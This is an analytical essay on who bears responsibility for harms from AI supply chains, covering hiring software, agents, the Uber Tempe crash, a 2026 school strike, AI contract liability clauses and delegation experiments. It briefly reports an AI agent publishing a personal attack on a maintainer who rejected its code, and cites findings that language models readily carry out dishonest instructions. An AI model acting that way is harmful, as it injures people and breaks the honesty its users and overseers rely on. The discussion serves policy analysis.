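Two companies can each test their own part and still miss a risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the accountant deserves a score of 74 and the employer's cut-off is 68. The developer tests its model alone and finds that a career gap lowers an applicant's score by 2 points. The vendor tests its scoring instruction on a different model and finds that a gap lowers the score by 3 points. If the two penalties added up, she would score 69 and get an interview. But the instruction tells the developer's model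 to concentrate on the thing it is biased about, so the combined penalty is 8 points. Her score falls to 66, and the recruiter never opens her file.

Someone who tested the finished product could still find this penalty. AI agents make such testing harder because the combination may not exist until the agent starts work. Reed and colleagues explain that the user of an agent sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means and can call on other software, including other AI agents. An employer might ask an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might order background checks from a service the employer has never heard of. Reed and colleagues warn that these other agents may be untrustworthy, that an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions, and that it may tolerate risks its user would not. Asking the agent to explain a decision may not help, since its explanation need not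 match how it reached that decision.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, call this *recursive diffusion*. Agents start sub-agents, which can start more, and the chain may grow faster than anyone can trace it. This is one of 20 conditions in their framework, which they built from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers. The conditions fall into nine categories:

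- Structural: networks of many actors, actors that nobody can punish, and gaps in regulation.
- Technological: systems that people cannot understand or trace, systems that work too fast or change too much for oversight, and machines that lack moral capacity.
- Normative: shifting blame, presenting AI as beyond human control, and putting profit first.

The researchers then applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a human-sounding identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The supply chain behind the agent included OpenClaw's developers, a model provider, plug-in authors and the operator, and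 the software's licence disclaimed liability.

Nguyen and colleagues' analysis is more moderate than their claim that some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". They think new rules or incentives could in principle fix most of the conditions, and that accountability is impossible only where it would require something like punishing a machine. In the matplotlib incident, a person had set the agent running, so a register of operators might have been enough to find them. The evidence on sub-agents is also thin. The researchers coded 15 passages as concerning recursive diffusion, and only four of those came from the interviews.

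### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

When the supply chain is hard to trace, people may blame whoever was closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator similarly absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

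The best-known test of the idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber disabled it while its own software was driving. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among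 the contributing factors.

Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors charged none of its engineers or managers. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

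The criminal cases fit Elish's idea well, since the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. Vasquez's role fits it less well, because she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash. She was at fault, but it is troubling that Uber had made one bored person the last safeguard and that no criminal court ever examined that decision. The recruiter with 400 applications is arguably closer to Elish's definition, because she couldn't have done her job properly however hard she tried.

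Uber also did not need to see past an accountability horizon, because it wrote the software, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and employed the operator. The operator can still be blamed when one company can see nearly the whole system.

### The strike on a school in Minab

A much harder case involves several organizations and a lot of secrecy. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

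The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of the same compound. According to The New York Times (2026), it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

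Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. The system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people were presumably working on them at once.

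The Pentagon has not published its account. On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the US was investigating but that only Iran targets civilians, according to PolitiFact. Within days, people who knew about the preliminary investigation told reporters that the US was responsible. In late June Trump still said "I don't think it was us", according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

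Leaks describe several failures. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people choosing targets missed the note, and some of the military's systems did not exchange data. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By September there were reports that the unreleased review also blamed reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

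Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the military's use of AI in the strike did not cross the company's "red lines" (News Times, *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, 2026). According to The Next Web, he also said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

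The three accounts do not necessarily conflict, because each concerns a different part of the process. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. Even if that is true, it may not excuse the systems' designers, because a program that accepts a ten-year-old label as current may be working as they intended.

It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only carried forward a label that people had already approved, or whether any language model processed that entry. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government told a court in June that it had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for strikes on Iran, so it is also uncertain which model it would have been. The people who, according to CNN, dismissed the warnings have not been publicly named.

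The findings may settle some of this. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July on pressure from Congress to release them. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was still unpublished on 26 November.

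If the leaks are accurate, the most important gap was inside the US government, where one part had noticed that the site was changing and another did not use that information. Anthropic says it could not see whether its model was even involved. That is plausible for a supplier to a classified system, but outsiders cannot check it. If the official account ends with "a human makes the final decision", the officer who approved the strike could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a label that came from another agency.

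### What companies could see if they asked

Companies could see much more if they chose to ask. Widder and Nafus point out that buyers of physical goods routinely question their suppliers. A buyer of AI could likewise request model cards and evidence that people consented to the use of their data, and ask what the workers who labelled it were paid. Suppliers can also learn about their customers. One interviewee's company gave away the same software both as an open-source release and as a download that required an email address. He preferred the download because the company then knew who its users were and could write to them.

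A firm with little bargaining power may be unable to learn about risks elsewhere in an AI supply chain, since a large developer can ignore a small vendor's questions. Checks on customers usually reveal only one or two steps of the chain. Secrecy is another obstacle. A computer science professor told Nguyen and colleagues that what a company uses AI for can be almost a trade secret. Some companies may also prefer not to ask, since knowing about a danger can make them liable for it.

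Better documentation would help only if it described the links between companies. Cobbe and colleagues observe that most existing documentation describes a single model or dataset. To reconstruct the accountant's rejection, an investigator would need the model version, the vendor's instruction as it stood that day, the text the model received, the score, the cut-off and whether the recruiter opened the file. Three companies hold those facts, so they would need to put a shared reference number on each record and keep the records for the same length of time. For an agent, the log would also have to show which other agents it used, who operated them and what they had permission to do.

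Under the two-way flow of information that NTIA recommended, the developer would also have to announce each update so that the vendor can repeat its tests, and the employer would have to report errors. Widder and Nafus suggest model cards that later users can add to when they find problems, with controls on who sees which details. Such controls would matter here because job applications contain a lot of personal information. Cobbe and colleagues add that a company does not know what to record if it does not know who may later demand an explanation. A law or contract could solve this by listing the required records in advance.

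Records do little good if people can ignore them. According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's platform already contained warnings about old intelligence. A stricter design would block any target whose data had passed a certain age until a named person rechecked it, and would log that person's name and what they looked at.

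## Contracts that pass liability to customers

Companies can agree in advance who will pay for risks, even when they cannot see one another's. Under most published AI contracts, the customer pays. Four clauses produce this result, and they are more effective together than any would be alone.

### The four clauses

A *warranty* is a promise about a product that the buyer can enforce. A *warranty disclaimer* withdraws such promises, including those the law would otherwise add to a sale. Businesses that build on Anthropic's models under its *Commercial Terms of Service* accept the service and its outputs "as is", with no promise that the outputs are accurate.

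A *liability cap* limits how much one party can recover from the other. Anthropic's cap is "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has the same limit, and ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, reports that the version dated January 2026 keeps it. Both providers also rule out compensation for most indirect losses, such as lost profits.

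A *customer indemnity* is a customer's promise to pay if an outsider sues the supplier. OpenAI's covers any claim related to an application that the customer built on its models. Anthropic's is narrower and mainly covers claims about the customer's inputs or about uses that break Anthropic's rules. Both providers exempt indemnities from the cap, so a customer can owe far more than it could recover. Each provider also indemnifies customers, but only against claims that the provider's products infringe intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) remove that protection for outputs if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature.

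A *duty to check outputs* makes the customer responsible for catching errors. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

Makers of hiring software use similar clauses with employers. Bullhorn (2026) makes its customers responsible for whether outputs are "accurate, non-biased, complete or sufficient" and requires them to indemnify it for claims that result. iCIMS (2025) requires customers to check every output "through human review" before relying on it. Some software vendors also bind their customers to the AI developer's terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three contracts that add Anthropic's terms to the vendor's own.

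### Who pays for one loss

Suppose a court awards $500,000 to the accountant and other applicants whom the ranking software marked down for career gaps. The employer pays the vendor $30,000 a year, and the vendor pays the developer $10,000 a year. Both contracts have all four clauses, with the supplier's liability capped at twelve months' fees and no cap on the customer's indemnity.

If the applicants sue the employer, the employer pays them $500,000 and then tries to recover the money from the vendor. The vendor replies that it never promised fair scores, and that the employer broke its duty to check them because the recruiter never opened the files. Even if the employer wins on both points, the cap limits its recovery to $30,000. The vendor might recover $10,000 of that from the developer. The vendor could also argue that money paid to rejected applicants is an indirect loss, and if that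 argument succeeds, it owes nothing.

| Whom the applicants sue | Developer's final cost | Vendor's final cost | Employer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (its best case) | $10,000 | $20,000 | $470,000 |
| Vendor | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Developer | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |

In the last two rows, indemnities let the vendor pass its bill to the employer and the developer pass its bill to the vendor. The vendor then passes the developer's bill on to the employer if the employer's indemnity is broad enough.

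Contribution, the right to recover other defendants' shares of the damages, may not protect the employer either. Anthropic's cap applies to negligence and product liability claims as well as to breach of contract, and a similar clause in the vendor's contract could limit what the employer recovers from the vendor. The employer has no contract with the developer, so no cap limits a contribution claim against the developer. But the developer could recover that money from the vendor under its indemnity, and the vendor could then recover it from the employer.

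All of this assumes that the employer can pay. If it goes bankrupt and the applicants sue the vendor or the developer, the vendor bears the loss, because it has promised to cover the developer. The developer bears the loss only if the applicants sue it and the vendor cannot pay either.

### How common the clauses are

Three recent studies examine the published terms of AI companies. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat from the position of a consumer in the EU. It covers 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. For each service, two annotators answered a codebook of 59 questions, and one annotator with experience of legal terms settled the 86 cases where a pair disagreed.

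All six services disclaim warranties, accept no liability for outputs and make users liable for them. None explains how users could control the outputs well enough to bear that responsibility. Users can change what they type, but the provider controls the model, its standing instructions and the filters. Mistral, the company behind Le Chat, also forbids customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires it, which could keep regulators from learning about harms.

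Pandit and colleagues argue that several of these terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. That would not help the employer in the example, because the EU's rules on unfair terms protect consumers rather than businesses.

Liability terms matter more for software agents, because they can act without anyone approving each step. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 documents for nine coding assistants and agents, last accessed on 12 February 2026, and found that every provider left users responsible for whether the output was correct and lawful. Two researchers coded the clauses for ownership, liability, data use and delegation to agents, and resolved unclear cases by discussion.

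The providers differed more on indemnities and liability caps. Replit, for example, requires users to cover any loss it incurs because of their use of its platform, while Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.

Treude observes that the terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user supervised them. OpenAI's terms of November 2026 include this sentence about its personal agents, called Dots: "You are responsible for actions they take". Treude thinks holding users responsible made sense when AI mostly completed a programmer's lines of code, but doubts that it suits agents that plan and carry out changes themselves.

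*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about which uses five model providers' terms allow. The researchers collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, then compared the other companies' terms with that list and added any clauses it lacked. All the providers except DeepSeek had special requirements for high-stakes uses. Anthropic and OpenAI required human involvement in such uses, and both counted employment as one.

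Breaking that requirement can trigger an indemnity. If the developer in the example used Anthropic's terms, rejecting applicants without opening their files could break the developer's usage rules. The vendor would then have to cover a claim against the developer, even though the employer's recruiter skipped the review.

None of the three studies shows what large customers negotiate in private. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Stanford, 2025) compares AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary cloud software, using data from TermScout, a company that sells contract reviews.

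| What the contract does | AI contracts | Ordinary cloud software |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

Mack describes the data as a sampling of contracts but does not give the number of AI contracts, so the small differences in the last two rows may mean nothing. TermScout also benefits if customers worry about what they sign. Still, the difference in warranties is large. Liability caps are normal across the software industry, and AI companies seem to have adopted them from there.

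Some companies, including OpenAI, warrant that their services match the documentation. But this warranty would help the vendor in the example only if the documentation had included a promise relevant to career gaps.

### What the contracts do to someone who never signed them

The accountant is not a party to any of these contracts, so a liability cap between the employer and the vendor does not reduce what she can claim from either of them. If the vendor is liable to her for $500,000 under discrimination law, it owes her the full amount even if the cap is lower.

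She generally cannot sue for breach of contract either. The employer may have promised the vendor that a person would review every score, but it did not make that promise to her. OpenAI's services agreement rules out any rights for third parties. Anthropic and OpenAI also send most disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private, so two companies could argue about whose mistake it was without her hearing of it.

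But the contracts still affect how likely someone like her is to be harmed, because a company has more reason to prevent a loss it will have to pay for. Suppose the vendor could spend $20,000 to test its scores on matched applications and fix what it found, and this would cut the chance of the $500,000 award from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is 8% of $500,000, or $40,000, so the test is worth doing.

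The vendor saves money by skipping the test unless the employer will pay more for a tested product. If the applicants sue the employer, the cap limits the vendor's loss to $30,000, so the test's benefit to the vendor is 8% of that, or $2,400. The employer would get the other $37,600 of the benefit, but it cannot rewrite the vendor's scoring instruction.

### When an indemnity has no money behind it

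An employer with enough bargaining power might reverse the usual terms and get the vendor to indemnify it, with no cap. But the employer can recover only what the vendor is able to pay, and most small vendors would need insurance to pay a large claim.

Insurers have begun to exclude these risks, according to the law firm Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for 2026 general liability policies. The exclusions remove cover for injury and damage "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", which the wording defines broadly enough to include almost any system that can produce text. Several major insurers have adopted these or similar exclusions. Some policies for directors and officers now have optional AI exclusions too.

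General liability insurance mostly covers bodily injury and property damage, so these exclusions matter more to a patient harmed by a hospital's AI than to the accountant. The accountant's case depends more on the vendor's *errors and omissions* policy, which covers mistakes by technology suppliers. Honigman warns that these policies often exclude losses from fabricated outputs and may also exclude algorithmic bias.

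Suppose the vendor has given the employer an uncapped indemnity, has $80,000 in the bank and holds a $2 million insurance policy that excludes algorithmic bias. The employer pays the applicants $500,000 and asks the vendor to reimburse it. The insurer refuses to pay, so the employer recovers at most $80,000. Some customers ask the vendor to name them on its policy as additional insureds, but the same exclusion would apply to them.

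An employer's promise to cover the vendor's liability is worth little if the employer is small and uninsured. A vendor that applicants can sue directly therefore has more reason to test its scores than the contract suggests.

Honigman advises companies on such contracts, and its article describes the exclusions but does not reproduce the insurance policies. Honigman also reports that most vendors' liability caps apply to their indemnities, but Anthropic and OpenAI exclude theirs. Some insurers now sell separate AI cover, though few companies have bought it. A customer can ask to see the vendor's insurance policy, including the exclusions, before signing.

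### Whether the customer can carry the risk

Suppliers can reasonably defend these clauses. A developer sells the same model to a customer who rewrites emails and to one who ranks job applicants, and doesn't control what either does with the output. Each customer knows how it will use the model, so it can decide how much checking the output needs and weigh the risk against the price. If the developer had to cover every possible loss, it would presumably charge the customer rewriting emails more to cover the risks of ranking job applicants.

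The law firm Morgan Lewis accepts part of this in *AI Deliverables and Liability*. It argues that unlimited responsibility would make a vendor the insurer of decisions it cannot control, but that a blanket disclaimer can leave a customer with risks the customer never controlled. It proposes assigning each risk to the party best placed to understand and reduce it.

Suppliers also sometimes know how customers will use their products. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms say its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Similarly, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot plausibly claim that it did not expect this use.

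The defence is weakest for small customers. A garden centre might pay $600 a year for the ranking software and get 60 applications, six of them from people with career gaps. The owner knows which job she is filling and can choose to read every file, so it is fair to hold her responsible for the cut-off and for files she ignores. But she cannot see the scoring instruction, and six applicants are too few to reveal a pattern. To price the risk, she would need to know how often the software makes this mistake. The vendor could work that out from thousands of customers' applications, but she has only her own. She probably cannot negotiate the contract, and if the software leads to a lawsuit against her, the most she can recover from the vendor is $600.

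Morgan Lewis's approach would make the vendor responsible for the career-gap penalty and the owner responsible for how she uses the scores. This is fairer than a blanket disclaimer but hard to apply when the penalty and her use of the scores caused the harm together. It would also excuse the vendor if the customer skipped a review that the contract required. A vendor could then take on very little liability in practice by requiring more review than a busy customer will do.

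## Evidence that dividing a decision weakens care

A vendor can save money by skipping a cheap test if its customers carry the liability. Economists have studied whether people and companies actually take less care when they share a decision, using laboratory experiments and the records of polluting factories.

Sharing a decision could weaken care in at least three ways. People may feel less responsible for the result, expect others to blame them less, or think the harm will happen whatever they do. These problems need different remedies. A legal penalty works mainly on people who expect to escape blame, while a procedure that lets any one person stop the harm works on people who think refusing is pointless.

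### Delegating an unfair choice

In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with someone who has no say. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let the dictators use an agent to make the division, and the outcomes became less fair. Their explanation is that the dictator feels less responsible, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) added punishment to measure blame as well. The 920 participants were students in Zurich, and most played only once. In each group of four, player A could split 20 points equally among the four, or give 9 each to A and B and 1 each to two receivers. In most versions, A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

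The receivers said in advance how they would punish every possible result. In one version, A could delegate to a computerized die instead of to B, and everyone knew the die had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A, in the version with the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
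| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B cut the punishment A received by more than two-thirds. It also gave A the highest expected payoff, 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for splitting equally and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly. When other groups played ten rounds, the receivers did not learn to punish A more, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

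Bartling and Fischbacher tested why people delegate by comparing versions of their game with and without punishment. The share of A players who delegated was 56% with punishment and 17% without it, which is good evidence that people delegate to avoid blame. In the version without punishment, six of the 35 A players delegated even though they risked losing money if B chose the equal split. They may have wanted to feel less responsible, but six people are too few to show much.

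In the experiment, delegation clearly moved the blame, but the evidence that it made outcomes worse is weaker. When receivers could punish, 39% of groups ended with the unfair split if A could delegate and 38% if A could not, because most B players who got the choice split the points equally. Without punishment, the figures were 80% and 65%, but with about 35 groups in each version, that difference could easily be chance.

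The die is the closest thing in this experiment to a machine. When A delegated to a person who then chose unfairly, A and B together lost about as many points to punishment as when A chose unfairly alone. When the die chose unfairly, they lost 3.66 points between them, about a quarter less than the 4.99 they lost when A made the choice in the same version. However, some AI systems are sold as good judges of job applicants, and people may well blame the maker of such a system in a way that they would not blame the maker of a die.

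Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility that predicts the punishments better than measures based on the outcome or on how unkind a player's choice was. Each person's share of responsibility is how much her action raised the probability of the harm, divided by the total increase. Participants expected about a third of B players to be unfair, so handing over the choice barely raised the probability of harm, and A's share was only 2%.

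The same measure applies to the hiring example. Suppose the accountant's chance of a wrongful rejection was 5% before anyone acted, the vendor's score raised it to 80%, and the recruiter's decision raised it to 100%. The vendor's share of the increase is 75/95, or 79%, and the recruiter's is 21%. But an applicant who knows only about the recruiter would attribute the whole increase to her, which is one way a moral crumple zone could form.

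Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) that found a similar effect with a different design. A dictator could take money from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it with a recipient. Observers could punish only the dictator, who had left the intermediary little choice, yet they punished him less than a dictator who kept the money directly.

### When nobody's choice seems to matter

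An employee who thinks that a harm is inevitable may see no point in refusing to take part. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with 252 people, mostly students, and real mice. In the individual condition, each of 124 people chose between receiving €10 and having a mouse killed, or receiving nothing and saving it. In the group condition, 128 people decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person chose it, eight mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been killed. The participants learned this afterwards.)

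A person in a group is *pivotal* if the other seven all refuse the money, because her refusal saves the mice only in that case. Suppose she values €10 at 1, counts the deaths as a moral loss of *c* and thinks she is pivotal with probability *p*. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c* to her. Refusing it is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, because the mice may die anyway. She therefore takes the money if *c* is no greater than 1/*p*. If she decides alone, *p* is 1, and she refuses if the death bothers her more than €10 would please her. If she thinks *p* is only 10%, she refuses only if the deaths bother her more than €100 would please her.

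Falk and colleagues found that 46.0% of people took the money when deciding alone and 58.6% did in groups (p = 0.04). People who thought their choice was less likely to determine the outcome were more likely to take it. They stated these beliefs only after choosing, so some may have been making excuses. But in a second experiment, in which people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a children's cancer charity, observers with no stake in the result held beliefs very similar to the participants'. That experiment also replicated the main effect.

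All the mice in the group condition died, compared with 46% in the individual condition. The group rule accounts for nearly all of this difference. Even if people in groups had taken the money only 46% of the time, the chance of all eight members refusing would have been about 0.7% (0.54⁸). If an organization's procedures let any one member cause harm, the organization can therefore cause much more harm without its members behaving much worse.

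Participants also overestimated their influence. Half of them put the chance that their choice would decide the outcome above 10%, but at the observed rate of refusal it was about 0.2%. Experience might therefore make people more selfish. When people repeated the choice in the charity experiment, they became more selfish in groups but not alone. In a version where they chose one after another, hardly anyone gave to the charity after learning that someone earlier had taken the money.

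The four parties in the hiring example face nearly the opposite rule, because any one of them could have prevented the rejections. The vendor is tempted to assume that the employer will catch its mistakes, which is more like bystanders each expecting someone else to help. The mouse experiment is a better model of a market in which several vendors could sell the employer the same untested software. One vendor's refusal would protect the accountant only if all its rivals refused too.

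### Delegating to an AI

A person who delegates a task to a machine can ask for a dishonest result without telling anyone to be dishonest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. According to an earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people requested more cheating when they could set a general goal or supply training examples than when they had to say exactly what to do.

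People were more dishonest when they delegated, whether they chose to or had to, so the result can't be explained only by dishonest people being more willing to delegate. The most likely explanation is that vague instructions make people feel less responsible. For example, an employer can ask software to find "candidates who will stay" and never have to tell anyone to reject people who cared for a parent, even if the software rejects them.

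The researchers also compared large language models with human agents. People giving instructions in ordinary language did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of humans, but the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently.

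That second finding holds whether or not anyone feels less responsible. A human agent can refuse an instruction, so replacing her with a machine that seldom refuses removes a check, even if the person giving the instruction is no worse than before.

Human agents are not always a good check, however. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), agents hired at a flat wage chose how hard to work and whether to give money to a third party or take it. The people who hired them set fairly ethical targets, but the agents on average took money from the third party. The contract terms still affected what agents did, even though nobody could enforce them. A clause requiring an employer to review every score might therefore have some effect even if the vendor never checks. However, a contract between companies is much more complex than an instruction to one person in a laboratory.

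### Structuring a company to limit liability

A company can also divide a decision by moving the risky part into a separate company. Under *limited liability*, the owners of a corporation normally lose no more than they have invested in it, whether they are individual shareholders or a parent company.

Suppose the vendor of the ranking software has $50 million and moves its hiring product into a subsidiary that has $200,000. If the rejected applicants win $500,000, the subsidiary pays them $200,000 and goes bankrupt, and the parent keeps everything else. Economists call a company that cannot pay what it would owe *judgment-proof*.

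With the subsidiary in place, the vendor avoids most of the loss from such an award without asking its customers to accept any of it. Its $20,000 test on matched applications cuts the chance of an award by eight percentage points, but that now saves the vendor only 8% of $200,000, or $16,000, so the test is no longer worth buying.

A court can sometimes make the parent pay by *piercing the corporate veil*, which means disregarding the legal separation between the two companies, if the parent used the subsidiary for fraud or did not really treat it as a separate company. But Akey and Appel (2020) explain in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that a parent can usually appoint a subsidiary's directors, set its targets and approve its spending without becoming liable for what the subsidiary does. So the vendor's parent could refuse to fund the test and still be protected.

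### Pollution after the Bestfoods ruling

Akey and Appel studied what happened when the US Supreme Court strengthened this protection. Under the 1980 law known as Superfund, the "owners or operators" of toxic sites must pay to clean them up, which costs an average of $43 million per site on the national priority list. Congress did not say when a parent company counted as an operator, and the federal appeals courts disagreed. In seven of the eleven regions, or circuits, a parent could be liable if it controlled its subsidiary or, in some, merely had the power to. In the other four, a parent was liable only if a court pierced the corporate veil.

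In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent company counts as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parent companies much more protection in seven circuits and changed little in the other four.

That made it possible to compare how pollution changed at plants in the seven circuits with how it changed at plants in the other four, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Anything that affected all the plants equally, such as a recession, cancels out. Akey and Appel used reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main comparison also adjusted for changes at each parent and in the use of each chemical, so a parent's financial troubles could explain the result only if they affected its plants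 in the seven circuits differently from its other plants.

After the ruling, plants in the seven circuits increased their ground pollution by 5–9% relative to plants in other circuits. They also became 15–17% less likely to change their production processes in ways that reduced pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the plants seem to have taken less care rather than produced more. The effects were concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, as one would expect, since a parent needs the protection only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

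Plants without a parent company showed no increase. They are a useful check because the ruling should not have affected them, but a local economic boom or a change in public attitudes probably would have.

The main challenge concerns how Akey and Appel measured pollution. They used the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds released, because nearly 85% of their observations were zero and zero has no logarithm. On this scale, going from no pollution to one pound counts as much as going from 10,000 pounds to 20,000. The 5–9% increase is relative to the average of that logarithm, so it does not mean plants released 5–9% more pounds.

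Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this method can give an effect the wrong sign. They re-estimated results from six finance papers, including Akey and Appel's, with a Poisson regression, which handles zeros without adding one. The estimates differed markedly in all six, and in three the sign reversed. Fitzgerald, Adema and Fiala found that the data behind 99.8% of the estimates they examined did not meet recent recommendations for using such transformations.

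The 5–9% figure therefore deserves little weight. The finding on pollution control is more reliable because the outcome is simply whether a plant made a change, which requires no logarithm. But plants made such changes in only about 5% of observations, so a fall of 15–17% is less than one percentage point. In another test, the probability that a plant released any of a given chemical into the ground rose by about 3 percentage points among plants with publicly traded parents. The increase across all subsidiaries was smaller and less certain.

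Another reason for caution is that the law varied among only eleven circuits, a small number for this kind of comparison. Akey and Appel repeated their main analysis eleven times, leaving out a different circuit each time, and the increase in measured pollution remained. One unusual circuit is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but this check does not solve the problem with the logarithm.

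### Small firms in hazardous industries

The subsidiaries in the Bestfoods study already existed, but companies may also create small firms, or buy from them, to shield their own assets from liability for dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that this is most tempting when a hazard causes enormous damages many years later, as with some industrial diseases. By the time the victims sue, a small company may have closed or paid out its profits.

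Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in US liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. If companies were separating dangerous work from their other assets, greater liability should have increased the number of small firms especially in the most hazardous sectors. A general rise in the number of small businesses would not produce that pattern.

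This is weaker evidence of a causal effect than the Bestfoods study. Hazardous sectors differ from safer ones in many ways, and new federal workplace-safety rules arrived at about the same time as the changes in liability. Small firms might also have entered because they were better at specialized work, and a count of new firms does not reveal why they were founded.

Later evidence from pollution is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental releases of pollutants across US states and over time, as states adopted their own versions of Superfund. It finds that small firms may have specialized in riskier production because they are partly sheltered from liability, but that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Large companies might therefore shift risk to existing suppliers without a noticeable rise in the number of suppliers.

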